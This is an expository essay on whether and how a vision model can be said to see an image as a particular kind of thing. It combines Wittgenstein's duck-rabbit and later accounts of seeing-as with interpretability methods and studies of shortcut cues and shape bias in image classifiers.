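# What it means for a vision model to see an image as a particular kind of thing, and what can show that it does

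## The question and the terms it needs

A vision model is a trained neural network that takes images as input and returns a label, a list of numbers, a sentence or another picture, depending on its design. Engineers and users often say that such a model sees a tumour in a scan or a face in a crowd. Philosophers and psychologists use a narrower term, *seeing-as*, for seeing a thing as one kind of thing when it could also be seen as another, and they call each way of seeing it an *aspect*. The questions of whether a vision model ever sees an image as something in this sense, and what evidence could establish that it does, belong partly to philosophy and partly to the study of neural networks.

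One example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing of an animal's head that people see sometimes as a duck with its bill to the left and sometimes as a rabbit with its ears laid back. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, showed it to five models of the LLaVA family, which answer questions about pictures in English. They asked each model to list every animal in the image and started its answer with the words "I see a". With the drawing upright, all five models gave more probability to "bird" or "duck" as the next word than to "rabbit". Rotating the drawing slightly was enough to make "rabbit" the more probable word.

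Suppose a visitor to the laboratory watches the upright trial, reads "I see a duck" on the screen, and says that the model sees the drawing as a duck. (The word "see" on the screen is not evidence for this, because the researchers typed it.) What has the visitor claimed?

### Three claims in one remark

The remark could mean at least three things, and some are much harder to establish than others.

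The weakest claim is that the model responds differently to ducks and to other things. This is a claim of discrimination across a whole range of images, and any difference in response makes it true, whatever produces that difference. Suppose the ducks in a collection of photographs happen to be brighter than everything else, because people photograph ducks on sunlit water. A light meter would discriminate the ducks from the rest of the collection, but nobody would say that it sees ducks.

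To claim that a model classifies an image is to claim more, that it has put this particular input under the heading "duck". The model therefore needs some output or internal state that stands for ducks and that it can apply to the wrong thing. A model that prints "duck" under a photograph of a goose has made a mistake, whereas the light meter cannot be mistaken about ducks because no position of its needle means "duck". But a model can classify an image without having any real alternative. One that had learnt about ducks but had never encountered anything like a rabbit might well classify the duck-rabbit as a duck, without "rabbit" ever having been a possible answer.

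Seeing-as is the strongest of the three. It means that the model sees this input as a duck when it could have seen it as something else. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the source of most later discussion of seeing-as, Wittgenstein remarks that a diner who looked at the cutlery and announced "Now I am seeing this as a knife and fork" would only puzzle the company. The phrase makes sense only when there is another way to see the thing, though the viewer doesn't have to be aware of it. Someone who has only ever taken the duck-rabbit for a rabbit will simply answer "a rabbit" when asked what it is, but a bystander who knows the figure can still say that he is seeing it as a rabbit. Likewise, a model that only ever answers "duck" may still be seeing the drawing as a duck, but we need other evidence that it could have seen a rabbit. The rotation result is only partial evidence, because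 a rotated drawing is a different input and the claim was about one drawing with two readings. Philosophers disagree about what seeing-as requires beyond a second available reading.

None of the three claims, as stated, is about whether the model consciously experiences a duck. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) uses Wittgenstein's distinction to study a model's internal state, but explicitly does not claim that the model has any experience of aspect-seeing.

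### From pixels to a word

A program first scales the drawing to a fixed size, say 336 by 336 pixels, and represents each pixel by three numbers, for red, green and blue, which makes 338,688 numbers in all. The network passes these through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies some further simple operations. The weights are the same for every picture, because they were fixed beforehand by training, which adjusted them over a great many examples until the outputs came close to the desired ones. The numbers that the network computes along the way, called its *activations*, vary from picture to picture. A list of activations is a vector, which can be thought of as a point, or a direction, in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries.

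A *classifier* assigns probabilities to a fixed list of labels. Its last layer computes a score zᵢ for each label i, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(zᵢ) by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the labels. The probabilities must add up to one, so a classifier whose list contains "duck" but neither "rabbit" nor "none of these" has to divide all the probability among the labels it has. Its output for the duck-rabbit therefore depends on the list as well as the drawing.

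An *image encoder* returns vectors rather than labels. A widely used one is part of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web. CLIP also has a text encoder, and training moved each picture's vector closer to the vector for its own caption and further from those for other captions. One can use CLIP as a makeshift classifier by encoding the phrases "a drawing of a duck" and "a drawing of a rabbit" and checking which vector is closer to the picture's.

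A *vision-language model*, or VLM, joins an image encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. The LLaVA models are VLMs, and the five that Takatsuki and colleagues tested all use the same kind of CLIP encoder. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder cuts the picture into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 pixels square, and computes a vector for each of the 576 patches. Each layer of the encoder updates these vectors using information from the others, so the vector for a patch on the duck's bill comes to depend on the rest of the head. A small network called the projector then converts the patch vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives them in one sequence with the typed question and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The system picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer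 is complete.

The word "duck" appears on the screen after a long chain of processing, and the visitor's remark doesn't specify where in that chain the model is supposed to see the image as a duck. The encoder might represent it as a duck before the language model processes it. Or the encoder's output might fit both animals, and the language model might determine which one is named. Agate's study investigates which of these happens in one VLM.

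### Instruments for looking inside

Interpretability is the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, and much of it concerns *features*. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that responds to a describable property of inputs, such as vertical edges or the colour red. Early work on image classifiers looked for such properties in single units. As models grew, researchers began to doubt that units and properties matched one to one. Many now suppose that each feature is a direction spread over many units, and that a network has a great number of these directions, nearly perpendicular to one another.

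Researchers also use "feature" to mean the property itself, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, which is the thing inside the system, and its content, which is what the vehicle stands for. It is safer to use "feature" only for the vehicle, because researchers often disagree about whether a given direction stands for, say, ducks.

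A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a model's activations. She might record the activations for a thousand pictures of ducks and a thousand of rabbits, then look for a weighted sum of their entries that is positive for ducks and negative for rabbits. If the sum also works on new pictures, the activations carry information about which animal is shown, but the model may not use that information.

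A researcher using a probe decides in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features out of many, and the researcher finds out afterwards what each feature responds to. Agate trained an SAE on the patch vectors of LLaVA's image encoder. This SAE has 65,536 features but can use only 32 of them for any one patch.

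The remaining two methods alter the activations. In *steering*, the researcher adds a feature's direction v, multiplied by a chosen strength α, to the activations h at some layer. The later layers then work on h + αv, and the researcher observes how the output changes. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on two images, such as a duck and a rabbit, and copies some of the activations from the duck run into the rabbit run. If the answer switches to "duck", the copied activations help cause that answer.

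The ambiguity in the visitor's remark does most harm in reports based on these methods. Researchers routinely write that a unit "detects dogs" or that a model "recognises" a face. Suppose a unit is highly active on photographs of dogs and quiet on everything else in the test set. The measurement directly shows only that the unit discriminates between dogs and the other things in the set. Saying that it detects *dogs* implies that it makes an error when it fires at a fox, but it may have responded correctly to a furry thing with pointed ears. Choosing between these descriptions requires an account of what makes the activation stand for one thing and not another. Williams and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask what makes a representation one of cats, and not of dogs or of cat-shaped things. Some philosophers look for the answer in the inputs that produce the representation, others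 in what the system does with it, and others in a match between the structure of the inner states and the structure of what lies outside. These proposals may disagree about a particular unit. A researcher who writes that a model recognises a face in a cloud also seems to be claiming seeing-as, since there is plainly a cloud to see as well.

The choice of claim has practical consequences. A hospital told that a model "sees tumours" will expect it to work on scans from a new machine. Evidence that the model discriminated well on scans from the old machine does not show that it will.

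### The duck-rabbit

The drawing began as a joke in the German humour magazine *Fliegende Blätter*, which printed the earliest known version, unsigned, on 23 October 1892. Its caption was a question about which animals are most alike, with the answer, rabbit and duck, printed underneath. *Harper's Weekly* published it in the United States on 19 November that year, according to the dates in MathWorld's online encyclopedia entry *Rabbit-Duck Illusion*. The American psychologist Joseph Jastrow used the figure in his 1899 article "The Mind's Eye" and again in his book *Fact and Fable in Psychology*.

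Jastrow set it among other reversible figures, such as outline cubes and a staircase that turns into an overhang. He wanted to show that seeing depends on the viewer as well as on the thing seen. When the lines fit more than one reading, familiarity and expectation help decide which one the viewer sees. He reported that most observers found it hard to keep seeing just one of the animals.

Philosophers know the duck-rabbit figure largely through Wittgenstein, who took it from Jastrow. Wittgenstein left the causes of a change of aspect to psychologists and was puzzled by the concept itself. A person who switches from the duck to the rabbit describes the change as if the object had altered, yet an exact copy of what she sees would be the same drawing before and after. The puzzle carries over to models, because someone could accept a complete causal account of how LLaVA comes to print "duck"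 and still ask whether the process amounts to seeing the drawing as a duck.

### Criteria, symptoms and language games

Wittgenstein distinguished a *criterion*, which makes a statement true, from a *symptom*, which only makes it likely. His example in the Blue Book, notes he dictated to students in Cambridge in the 1930s, is a doctor who is asked why he says a man has angina (the throat infection, not the heart complaint). Suppose medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. If the doctor answers that he found the bacillus in the man's blood, he is giving the criterion, which is part of what the word "angina" means. If he answers that the man's throat is inflamed, he is giving a symptom. Doctors learned from experience that inflamed throats go with the bacillus, and they might have found otherwise, so the claim that a man with an inflamed throat always has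 angina is a hypothesis.

Wittgenstein did not think the line between criteria and symptoms was always sharp. He observed that doctors often use the name of a disease without ever having decided which phenomena define it and which only accompany it, and that they can be led to adopt a former symptom as the definition. The wording of a question also doesn't reliably show whether someone wants a criterion or a symptom. Hertzberg points out in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* that people who ask "How does one know?" are typically asking for empirical evidence.

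This distinction matters for the visitor's remark. Doctors could learn that inflamed throats go with the bacillus because they could look for the bacillus separately. If a researcher finds a feature that is active whenever a VLM answers "duck", she has a symptom of the answer. To call it a symptom of the model's *seeing a duck*, she needs an independent way to tell when the model sees a duck, and the answer "duck" may itself be only a symptom of that. With people the problem seldom arises, because what they say about a picture is accompanied by what they point to, how they would copy it and what surprises them about it, and other people know how to interpret all this. It is far from obvious which of these things could serve as criteria for a model.

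The last term, *language game*, concerns where words like "duck" get their meaning. Near the start of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls out a word, and the assistant brings the stone he has learnt to bring for it. Children would learn this language by training. A teacher points to a stone and says the word, and the child comes to act on it as others do. Wittgenstein calls the words together with the actions that belong to them a language game. If the assistant brings a beam when the builder calls "Slab!", the mistake matters to both of them because they are trying to build a wall.

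A VLM was also trained on words paired with things, or at least with pictures of them, and the training procedure changed its weights whenever its output missed the target. But unlike the builders, it doesn't use the words to build anything. Someone persuaded by the builders example may therefore doubt that the model's "duck" is a use of the word at all. If that doubt is right, no measurement of the model's activations would show that it sees a duck.

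## What philosophical accounts of seeing-as require

It is doubtful whether a model can use the word "duck", and philosophers disagree about what else a viewer needs in order to see the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck. Some think the viewer must have the concept of a duck. Others, at the opposite extreme, think the drawing only has to strike her as more like the ducks she has seen than like the rabbits. A model could meet the requirements of one account but not another, so an experimenter has to know which account she is testing the model against.

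### Noticing an aspect

Most of the accounts respond to Wittgenstein's remarks in Part II, section xi, of the *Investigations*, which the fourth edition titles *Philosophy of Psychology*. He begins with two uses of the word "see". The first is for seeing something you could describe or sketch, and the second is for seeing a likeness between two faces. Another person may see both faces clearly, and could even draw them accurately, without seeing the likeness. If she then notices it, she sees the faces differently, though she also sees that they have not changed. Wittgenstein calls this "noticing an aspect".

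According to Wittgenstein, a person who notices a likeness between two faces perceives an internal relation between a face and other objects, rather than a property of either face, such as its colour. Someone who sees the duck-rabbit as a rabbit can explain what she sees by pointing to other pictures of rabbits.

Wittgenstein ties seeing an aspect to the will and to ability. Someone can try to follow the order "Now see the figure like this", but not "Now see this leaf green". Only someone who knows the shapes of ducks and rabbits can see the duck-rabbit in both ways, and a pupil who has only just met the words "apex" and "base" cannot yet mean anything by "Now I am seeing this as the apex". He calls the mastery of a technique the "substratum" of the experience. He admits that this sounds odd, because nobody needs a skill to have toothache, and concludes that "experience" is a different, though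 related, concept here. Not every figure demands the same ability. The "double cross" can be seen as a white cross on black or a black cross on white, and a child who cannot yet talk might report the change by pointing at a separate white cross and then at a black one.

A person can also know what a drawing represents without seeing it that way. An engineer may read a drawing of a cube like a blueprint, working out which line is which edge. Wittgenstein thinks that "fine shades of behaviour", such as the gestures people use to indicate depth, distinguish her from someone who sees the cube. Similarly, if he heard someone talk in a certain way about the expression on the rabbit's face in the duck-rabbit drawing, he would say that she was now seeing it as a rabbit. A VLM's one-word answer, such as "duck", doesn't show these shades of behaviour, and someone who had only worked out what the drawing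 represents would give the same answer.

Wittgenstein imagines people who cannot see something as something, and calls them aspect-blind. An aspect-blind man can pick out the figures that contain a black cross and recognise a drawing of a cube as a representation of a cube. But the drawing never switches from one aspect to another for him, and his whole attitude to pictures differs from ours. Wittgenstein compares the condition to lacking a musical ear, and leaves open whether such a man would also miss the likeness between two faces. An aspect-blind man would do well at labelling, so a model's accurate labels may not show that it sees an image as something.

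Wittgenstein imagines a physiological explanation of seeing aspects, in which a person's eyes scan a figure along one path while they see one aspect and along another path when the aspect changes. Someone might conclude that seeing an aspect is a kind of seeing after all. Wittgenstein answers that this person has introduced a new criterion of seeing, which can conceal the old problem but not solve it. A researcher who defined "seeing a rabbit" in a vision-language model as the activity of a certain feature would also be introducing a new criterion. She is free to do so, as doctors are free to redefine angina, but her definition would not show whether the model sees rabbits in the original sense.

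### Do aspects last?

Readers of these remarks disagree about how common aspect perception is. Stephen Mulhall argued in *On Being in the World* (1990) that people perceive aspects continuously, and that the sudden change from duck to rabbit only makes their normal relation to things noticeable. Baz replies in *Wittgenstein on Aspect Perception* that aspects can only dawn, and that an aspect lasts only as long as the viewer attends to the object in a particular way. If someone asks which way the letter F is facing, it may strike you as facing right, but that doesn't mean you saw every F you have ever read as facing one way or the other.

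The example is persuasive for the letter F, but less so for the person who has always taken the duck-rabbit for a rabbit, since Wittgenstein allows a bystander to say that this person sees it as a rabbit. The dispute affects what an experimenter should look for. If Mulhall is right, a model that steadily treats a drawing as a duck is at least a candidate for seeing-as. If Baz is right, the experimenter needs an episode in which something changes while the drawing stays the same. An image encoder that processes a still picture once leaves no time for an aspect to dawn, but a VLM that writes a long answer at least has earlier and later stages to compare.

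Baz also thinks that focusing too much on the duck-rabbit has misled readers. When someone notices a likeness between two faces, the likeness does not replace a rival aspect. Dinishak, in *Embracing the In-Betweenness of Aspect-Perception's Normative and Evaluative Dimensions*, gives the example of a puzzle picture in which meaningless splotches suddenly become a sniffing Dalmatian. A viewer who doesn't see the dog sees no aspect at all. So requiring a second reading suits the duck-rabbit but is a little too strict in general. It is enough that the viewer could have looked at the same picture and failed to see it that way.

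### Concepts, theories and attention

Many philosophers explain seeing-as with concepts. On their view, a person who sees the duck-rabbit as a duck has the concept *duck* as part of her perception, and when she switches to seeing a rabbit, the concept *rabbit* replaces it. Baz names P. F. Strawson and Richard Wollheim among those who identify aspects with concepts. On this view, evidence of seeing-as would start with evidence that the viewer has the concept, for instance that she knows ducks are birds and expects them to have webbed feet. A VLM can easily produce such statements, but it would be harder to show that the model already used the concept while processing the picture, rather than only when composing the answer.

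Baz objects to explaining seeing-as in terms of concepts, because concepts are general and separable from the particular thing seen. Someone who hears over the telephone that there is a knife and fork on the table can know exactly what the speaker sees. But if the speaker is struck by a likeness, she would have to look for it herself, or remember having seen it, to know what he sees. Baz adds that a person who sees the duck-rabbit as a duck doesn't judge that it is one. A defender of concepts can reply to this last point that a concept might affect how a thing looks even if the viewer doesn't believe the concept applies.

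In *Patterns of Discovery*, Hanson (1965) argues that an observer's whole theory plays a part in seeing. He imagines the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe on a hill at dawn. Kepler thinks that the earth moves and the sun is fixed, and Tycho thinks the reverse. The same light reaches their eyes, and they would make the same sketch. Hanson rejects the common view that they see the same thing and then interpret it differently, because interpreting is an activity that a person can be halfway through. Herodotus was once halfway through interpreting the Persian wars, but nobody is ever halfway through interpreting a drawing of a cube as a box seen from above. Hanson holds that the theory is in the seeing from the outset and organises the visible elements, much as a plot holds the details of a story together without being another detail.

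Hanson would probably have dismissed the question of where in a VLM the seeing happens, because he held that people see, whereas "cameras, and eye-balls, are blind". But his argument about half-finished interpretations does not carry over to these systems, because an engineer can stop a VLM between the image encoder and the language model. Whatever is true of human observers such as Kepler, the VLM has at that point processed the optical pattern and not yet produced a word.

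His best-known claim is that prior knowledge of a thing shapes the observation of it. Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) criticises this claim as vague. It is also too easy for vision models to satisfy, since training shapes every response a network gives. In *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, Yamaguchi and Sugio (2025) more definitely treat a theory as a constraint on which models of the world are admissible, not simply as a prior, which is the probability an observer gives a hypothesis before looking. A classifier with no label for rabbits is under roughly this kind of constraint, while one that has the label but seldom uses it has only a low prior for rabbits.

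One of Hanson's drawings looks like a bird in one setting and like an antelope in another, and he asks whether people who had seen birds but never antelopes could see the antelope. An experimenter could test a vision model similarly by surrounding the duck-rabbit with other pictures, or changing the text before it, and checking whether the model's predictions about the animal change along with the name it outputs.

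Nanay (2009), in *Attention and perceptual content*, appeals to attention instead. He takes the content of a perception to be the sum of the properties it attributes to the scene. Some properties are more specific than others, as scarlet is more specific than red, and on his account attention makes the perceived property more specific. When you attend to the colour of your office telephone, you perceive a particular shade, but most of the time you perceive the telephone only as light-coloured.

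Nanay applies this to a figure that people can see either as a square or as a diamond. Seeing it as a square requires perceiving its corners as right angles. Seeing it as a diamond does not, and because people can attend to only a few properties at once, someone attending to the features of a diamond probably doesn't perceive the corners that way. The same lines therefore produce two perceptions with different contents. If a model worked like this, its activations should carry more precise information about the corners when it answers "square" than when it answers "diamond". (Engineers also use "attention" to name the operation that mixes information from different patches, but the shared name is no evidence that the operation does what Nanay describes.) It is less clear which properties would become more specific when someone switches from seeing a duck to seeing a rabbit in the duck-rabbit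 figure.

### Chair, armchair or furniture?

Gauker (2017), in *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as*, argues that perceptions contain no concepts. By concepts he means the parts that make up thoughts, as words make up sentences. If perceptions had such parts, it should sometimes be possible to say which ones. But Gauker finds no way to choose whether the content of a perception of a brown wooden Windsor armchair is "that's a chair", "that's a Windsor chair", "that's a wooden armchair" or "that's a wooden piece of furniture". He concludes that perceptions do not contain general concepts.

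Gauker thinks that appealing to concepts so specific that they have no subdivisions, such as an exact shape or an exact shade, fails as well. From a certain angle, a solid blue slab can look just like two half-slabs, the upper one moved forward and trimmed to fit, and nothing in the experience favours one shape over the other. A solid slab is the normal cause of such an experience, but this does not settle which exact shape the experience represents, because the normal cause covers a whole range of shapes and any exact shape within it has a probability of zero. Colours raise a similar difficulty. Two patches can look the same brown, one on a red background and one on a blue, but turn out to be very different colours without the backgrounds. The experience can represent the exact shade of at most one of them, and there is no reason to say which.

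Some defenders of concepts reply that the content may be unconscious, so a perceiver's failure to name it proves nothing. Gauker answers that many of them also think perceptions justify beliefs, which would leave them with a justification that nobody can put into words. He adds that experiments should at least be able to identify the concept, and he cannot imagine any that would. Finding that people are insensitive to some of the differences between chairs would not show that their perception sorts the chairs into a kind.

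A defender might test whether looking at a long series of very different chairs makes it harder for people to see a chair in an ambiguous drawing afterwards, while a series of tables and lamps has no such effect. That result would seem to favour "chair" over "furniture". But chairs also tend to look more like one another than like lamps, so Gauker could attribute the effect to resemblance. The experimenter would then have to show that the effect persists with chairs that look no more alike than a chair and a lamp do. The defender could instead say that the perception contains all four concepts, but she would then have to explain why it contains only those four.

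Nanay's account provides a better reply. If attention determines how specific the perceived properties are, the answer to the question about the armchair depends on what the viewer attends to, which a psychologist can control. Someone walking past may perceive only a brownish thing of roughly that shape, while a buyer perceives the exact curve of the arms. So general content need not be arbitrary.

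But Gauker can accept most of this. He allows that a perception is often only an imprecise measurement, and a perception might represent something as light-coloured without having a part that works like a word. *Wooden* and *armchair* also aren't more and less specific versions of one property, as scarlet and red are, so attention could not decide between them just by making a property more specific. His challenge still applies to concepts of kinds, such as *chair*. It rests on the lack of a good answer, though, and he describes it as a doubt rather than a refutation.

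### Seeing-as without concepts

Gauker uses positions in a space instead of concepts. The space has a dimension for every physical quality that people can perceive, from colour to the jerkiness of a squirrel's movements, and each object has a location in it. The perceiver has an inner space with corresponding dimensions. A perception is a mark in this inner space, and the mark records the object's location more or less accurately. The closer two marks are, the more alike the objects seem.

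He argues that a mark is not a concept, just as a thermometer reading is not a concept. A concept is not a region of the space either. Suppose someone sees a penguin for the first time, does not recognise it as a bird, and then learns that it is one. If her concept *bird* were a region, the region would have had to grow to include penguins, and she would now have a different concept. But she still has the same concept, and has learnt that it applies to penguins.

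Gauker distinguishes three kinds of seeing-as in these terms. The duck-rabbit is a case of *ambiguity resolution*. The drawing is so schematic that the viewer has some choice about where to put its mark, and seeing it as a duck just means putting the mark closer to the marks of ducks. *Heightened discrimination* comes with expertise. A person who has studied many leaves has many marks in that part of the space and uses them as landmarks to place the next leaf more exactly. Gauker thinks the third kind, *dimension addition*, is less obvious in ordinary experience. An object such as the family dog may become so familiar that likeness to it becomes a dimension of its own, which changes how similar other things seem to one another.

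To show that resolving ambiguity requires no concepts, he draws two unfamiliar objects, a box with a tapering hole through it and a tube coming out of a rectangular base. Readers have no ready-made concept of either kind, and would have to make up a rule to decide whether the kind includes an object with a rectangular tube, or a squat one. Yet they can see a single ambiguous figure as either object, as they can check for themselves. This is good evidence that seeing-as does not require a concept of the kind of thing seen. Concepts may still play a part when someone who has the concept *duck* looks at the duck-rabbit. The example also fits Wittgenstein's condition that the viewer be conversant with the shapes of the two animals, which arguably requires less than having concepts of them.

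Gauker proposes to map the inner space by asking people whether x is more like y than like z, or by testing whether seeing x better prepares them to find y or z. He would then use a statistical technique called multidimensional scaling to look for an arrangement of points that fits the results. He grants that this may fail, because asking and testing might give different results, or every new object might require another dimension. An experimenter can compute the distances between a VLM's vectors directly, but would still have to find out whether those distances affect what the model does.

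### One drawing, one position

In an invented space with only two dimensions, pictures of ducks cluster at (0, 0), pictures of rabbits cluster at (9, 6), and the duck-rabbit lies between them at (3, 4). The duck-rabbit is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from the ducks and √(6² + 2²) ≈ 6.3 from the rabbits. On Gauker's account, a viewer whose mark is at (3, 4) sees a duck. To see a rabbit, she has to move the mark, say to (6, 4), which is about 7.2 units from the ducks and 3.6 from the rabbits.

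On this account, an image encoder with fixed weights might see the duck-rabbit as a duck, but it cannot switch to seeing it as a rabbit while the drawing stays the same. Its output is a function f(x, w) of the picture x and the weights w. If neither changes, the output doesn't change either, so an encoder that puts the duck-rabbit at (3, 4) once will put it there every time, unless someone builds randomness into it. (The 576 patch vectors of LLaVA-1.5 can count together as one point in a very large space.) Rotating the drawing may well move the point, but only by changing x.

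A stage after the encoder could produce the switch. Suppose that a typed question causes the language model to ignore the first dimension. On the second dimension alone, the drawing is 4 units from the ducks and 2 from the rabbits, so it now counts as more like a rabbit, although the encoder's point has not moved. This resembles what Nanay says about attention, and also Gauker's dimension addition, where similarities change because the space does. One could reasonably say that the VLM as a whole had switched. In LLaVA the question reaches only the language model, so an instruction to look for a rabbit can take effect only there, if at all.

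A change in the word a VLM prints would not be enough to show a change in how it sees the drawing. If the model gives "duck" a probability of 0.6 and "rabbit" 0.3, and picks its words at random in those proportions, it will sometimes print one and sometimes the other, even though it processes the drawing the same way each time.

Applying the account to models faces two further obstacles. Gauker explains what a mark corresponds to by asking where the object would have to be if the perceiver had recorded the mark in the way that is biologically normal for its species. A VLM has no species, and although the way it places pictures like those in its training set could perhaps serve as the norm instead, someone would have to argue for that. Gauker also concludes that all of a normal adult's visual perceptions are cases of seeing-as, because past experience has shaped where every mark goes. By that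 standard, every output of a trained encoder might qualify, and "the model sees the drawing as a duck" would mean much less than it seems to.

### A picture of a duck and a duck

Someone who says that a model sees a drawing as a duck could mean that it sees a picture of a duck, or that it takes a duck to be present. Dinishak contrasts aspect perception with mistaking a bird for a plane. Other people say that the mistaken person sees the bird as a plane, but he himself says "It's a plane!", and he is wrong. A person who sees the double cross as a black cross on a white ground does not believe that it really is one, so she is not wrong in the same way. Seeing-as still has limits, because someone who claims to see the duck-rabbit as a skunk should be able to say which parts of the figure are which parts of the skunk.

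Wollheim came to think that pictures need their own notion, which he called seeing-in. According to Alloa (2011), in *Seeing-as, Seeing-in, Seeing-with*, Wollheim held that the viewer attends to the thing depicted and to the features of the medium at the same time. The art historian Ernst Gombrich had maintained that she can attend to only one at a time. If Wollheim is right, someone who mistakes a painted duck for a real one is not seeing the painting as a picture. Alloa also cites Watanabe and colleagues, who in 1995 trained pigeons to tell cubist paintings from impressionist ones. The birds made almost no mistakes, but Alloa thinks it improbable that they recognised the women or the fruit in the paintings. If Alloa is right, a viewer can sort pictures very well without seeing in them what they depict.

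A classifier that gives the label "duck" to both a photograph of a duck on a pond and a photograph of a duck painted on a sign has not shown whether it treats the painted duck as a duck or as a picture of one, if it does either. An experimenter could ask a vision-language model (VLM) whether the animal might fly away. A driving system is easier to test because it acts on what it detects. If it brakes for a pedestrian printed on the side of a bus, it is treating the picture as a person, but if it detects the figure and drives on, it may be treating it as a picture.

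The philosophers wrote with human viewers in mind, but each account suggests a test for a model.

| Account | What seeing the drawing as a duck requires | A test for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Wittgenstein | Familiarity with the animals, and an ability that shows in fine shades of behaviour | Ask for the other animal, and check whether remarks about its expression and gaze change along with its name |
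| Mulhall | A continuous way of perceiving the drawing | Check whether the model treats the drawing as a duck across many tasks without prompting |
| Baz | An aspect that dawns while the drawing stays the same | Keep the image fixed and look for a change in the course of one answer |
| Concepts as part of perception | The concept *duck* in the perception itself | Check whether whatever does the work of the concept in the model's reasoning is already active while it processes the picture |
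| Hanson | Knowledge that organises what the viewer sees | Change the surrounding pictures or text, and check whether expectations about the animal change |
| Nanay | Attention that makes some properties more specific than others | Compare how precisely the activations represent each part of the figure under the two readings |
| Gauker | A position closer to ducks than to rabbits | Measure the distances, and check whether they change with the answer while the image stays fixed |

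## What correct labelling can show

People who want to know what a model sees usually start by showing it a picture and checking whether it gives the right name, which is easier to set up than most of these tests. A researcher can quickly collect and mark thousands of names, and a wrong name is a definite mistake. A model that reliably names ducks in new photographs can't be guessing or looking up the answers in its training set. But the right name doesn't show what the model responded to in the photograph.

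### Wolves in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers made the classifier bad on purpose to find out whether users would notice, though the story is sometimes retold as an accident.

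Researchers showed people ten of a classifier's answers. Eight were right, and the two wrong ones were for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. More than a third of the participants trusted the classifier, and slightly less than half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Trust dropped substantially once the researchers added explanations of the individual answers, although the sample was small.

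Researchers use the word *shortcut* for a cue, like the snow, that goes with the right label in the test images but isn't what makes the label right. On those ten photographs, the rule "snow means wolf" gives eight correct answers. Without the two exceptions, it would have scored 100%, the same as a rule that really picked out wolves. Adding ten thousand more wolves in snow would not have separated the two rules, because a test can separate rules only if they give different answers on some of its images.

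The classifier may not have misjudged the husky in the snow. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, suggests that for such a system the word "wolf" may refer to snow. If so, the classifier applied the label correctly and the users misread it.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

To find out which of two cues a model follows, an experimenter can test it on images in which the cues conflict. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made such images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. One of their images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories and computed a *shape bias*, nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ), where nₛ is the number of images that an observer labels by shape and nₜ is the number labelled by texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

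*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole image. For some years, many researchers considered it settled that CNNs rely on texture and people on shape.

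This finding now looks specific to the models and images tested. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the image than the shape did. The human participants had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture increases models' shape bias, even though the object's shape is exactly as visible as before.

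The score itself is also misleading, because it leaves out answers that name neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compare a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% with one that manages 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, though the first names either one in only 10% of images. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When CNNs could use all their ImageNet labels, they named the shape in 4% of the conflict images on average and the texture in 21%, so three answers in four named neither. When the experimenter counted only labels from the test's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with the full list of labels and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and the same images.

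Burgert and colleagues removed cues instead of setting them against each other. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using large pieces to destroy the overall shape and small ones to destroy local shape as well. In other versions they smoothed away the texture or removed the colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each observer kept.

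| Observer | Overall shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP's image encoder | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Smoothing hurt the older ResNet-50 far less than shuffling, which broke up the small parts of objects. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model depended mainly on texture. A better training procedure recovered much of the loss from shuffling without changing the architecture. CLIP's scores were closest to the human ones, but CLIP and people may still have mislabelled different pictures. As Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and these may cause some of the loss.

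The cue a network relies on can also vary with its training data. The same architecture depended more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. Relying on colour may be appropriate for a medical classifier, because colour is sometimes diagnostic, but the classifier might fail if a laboratory changed its stain.

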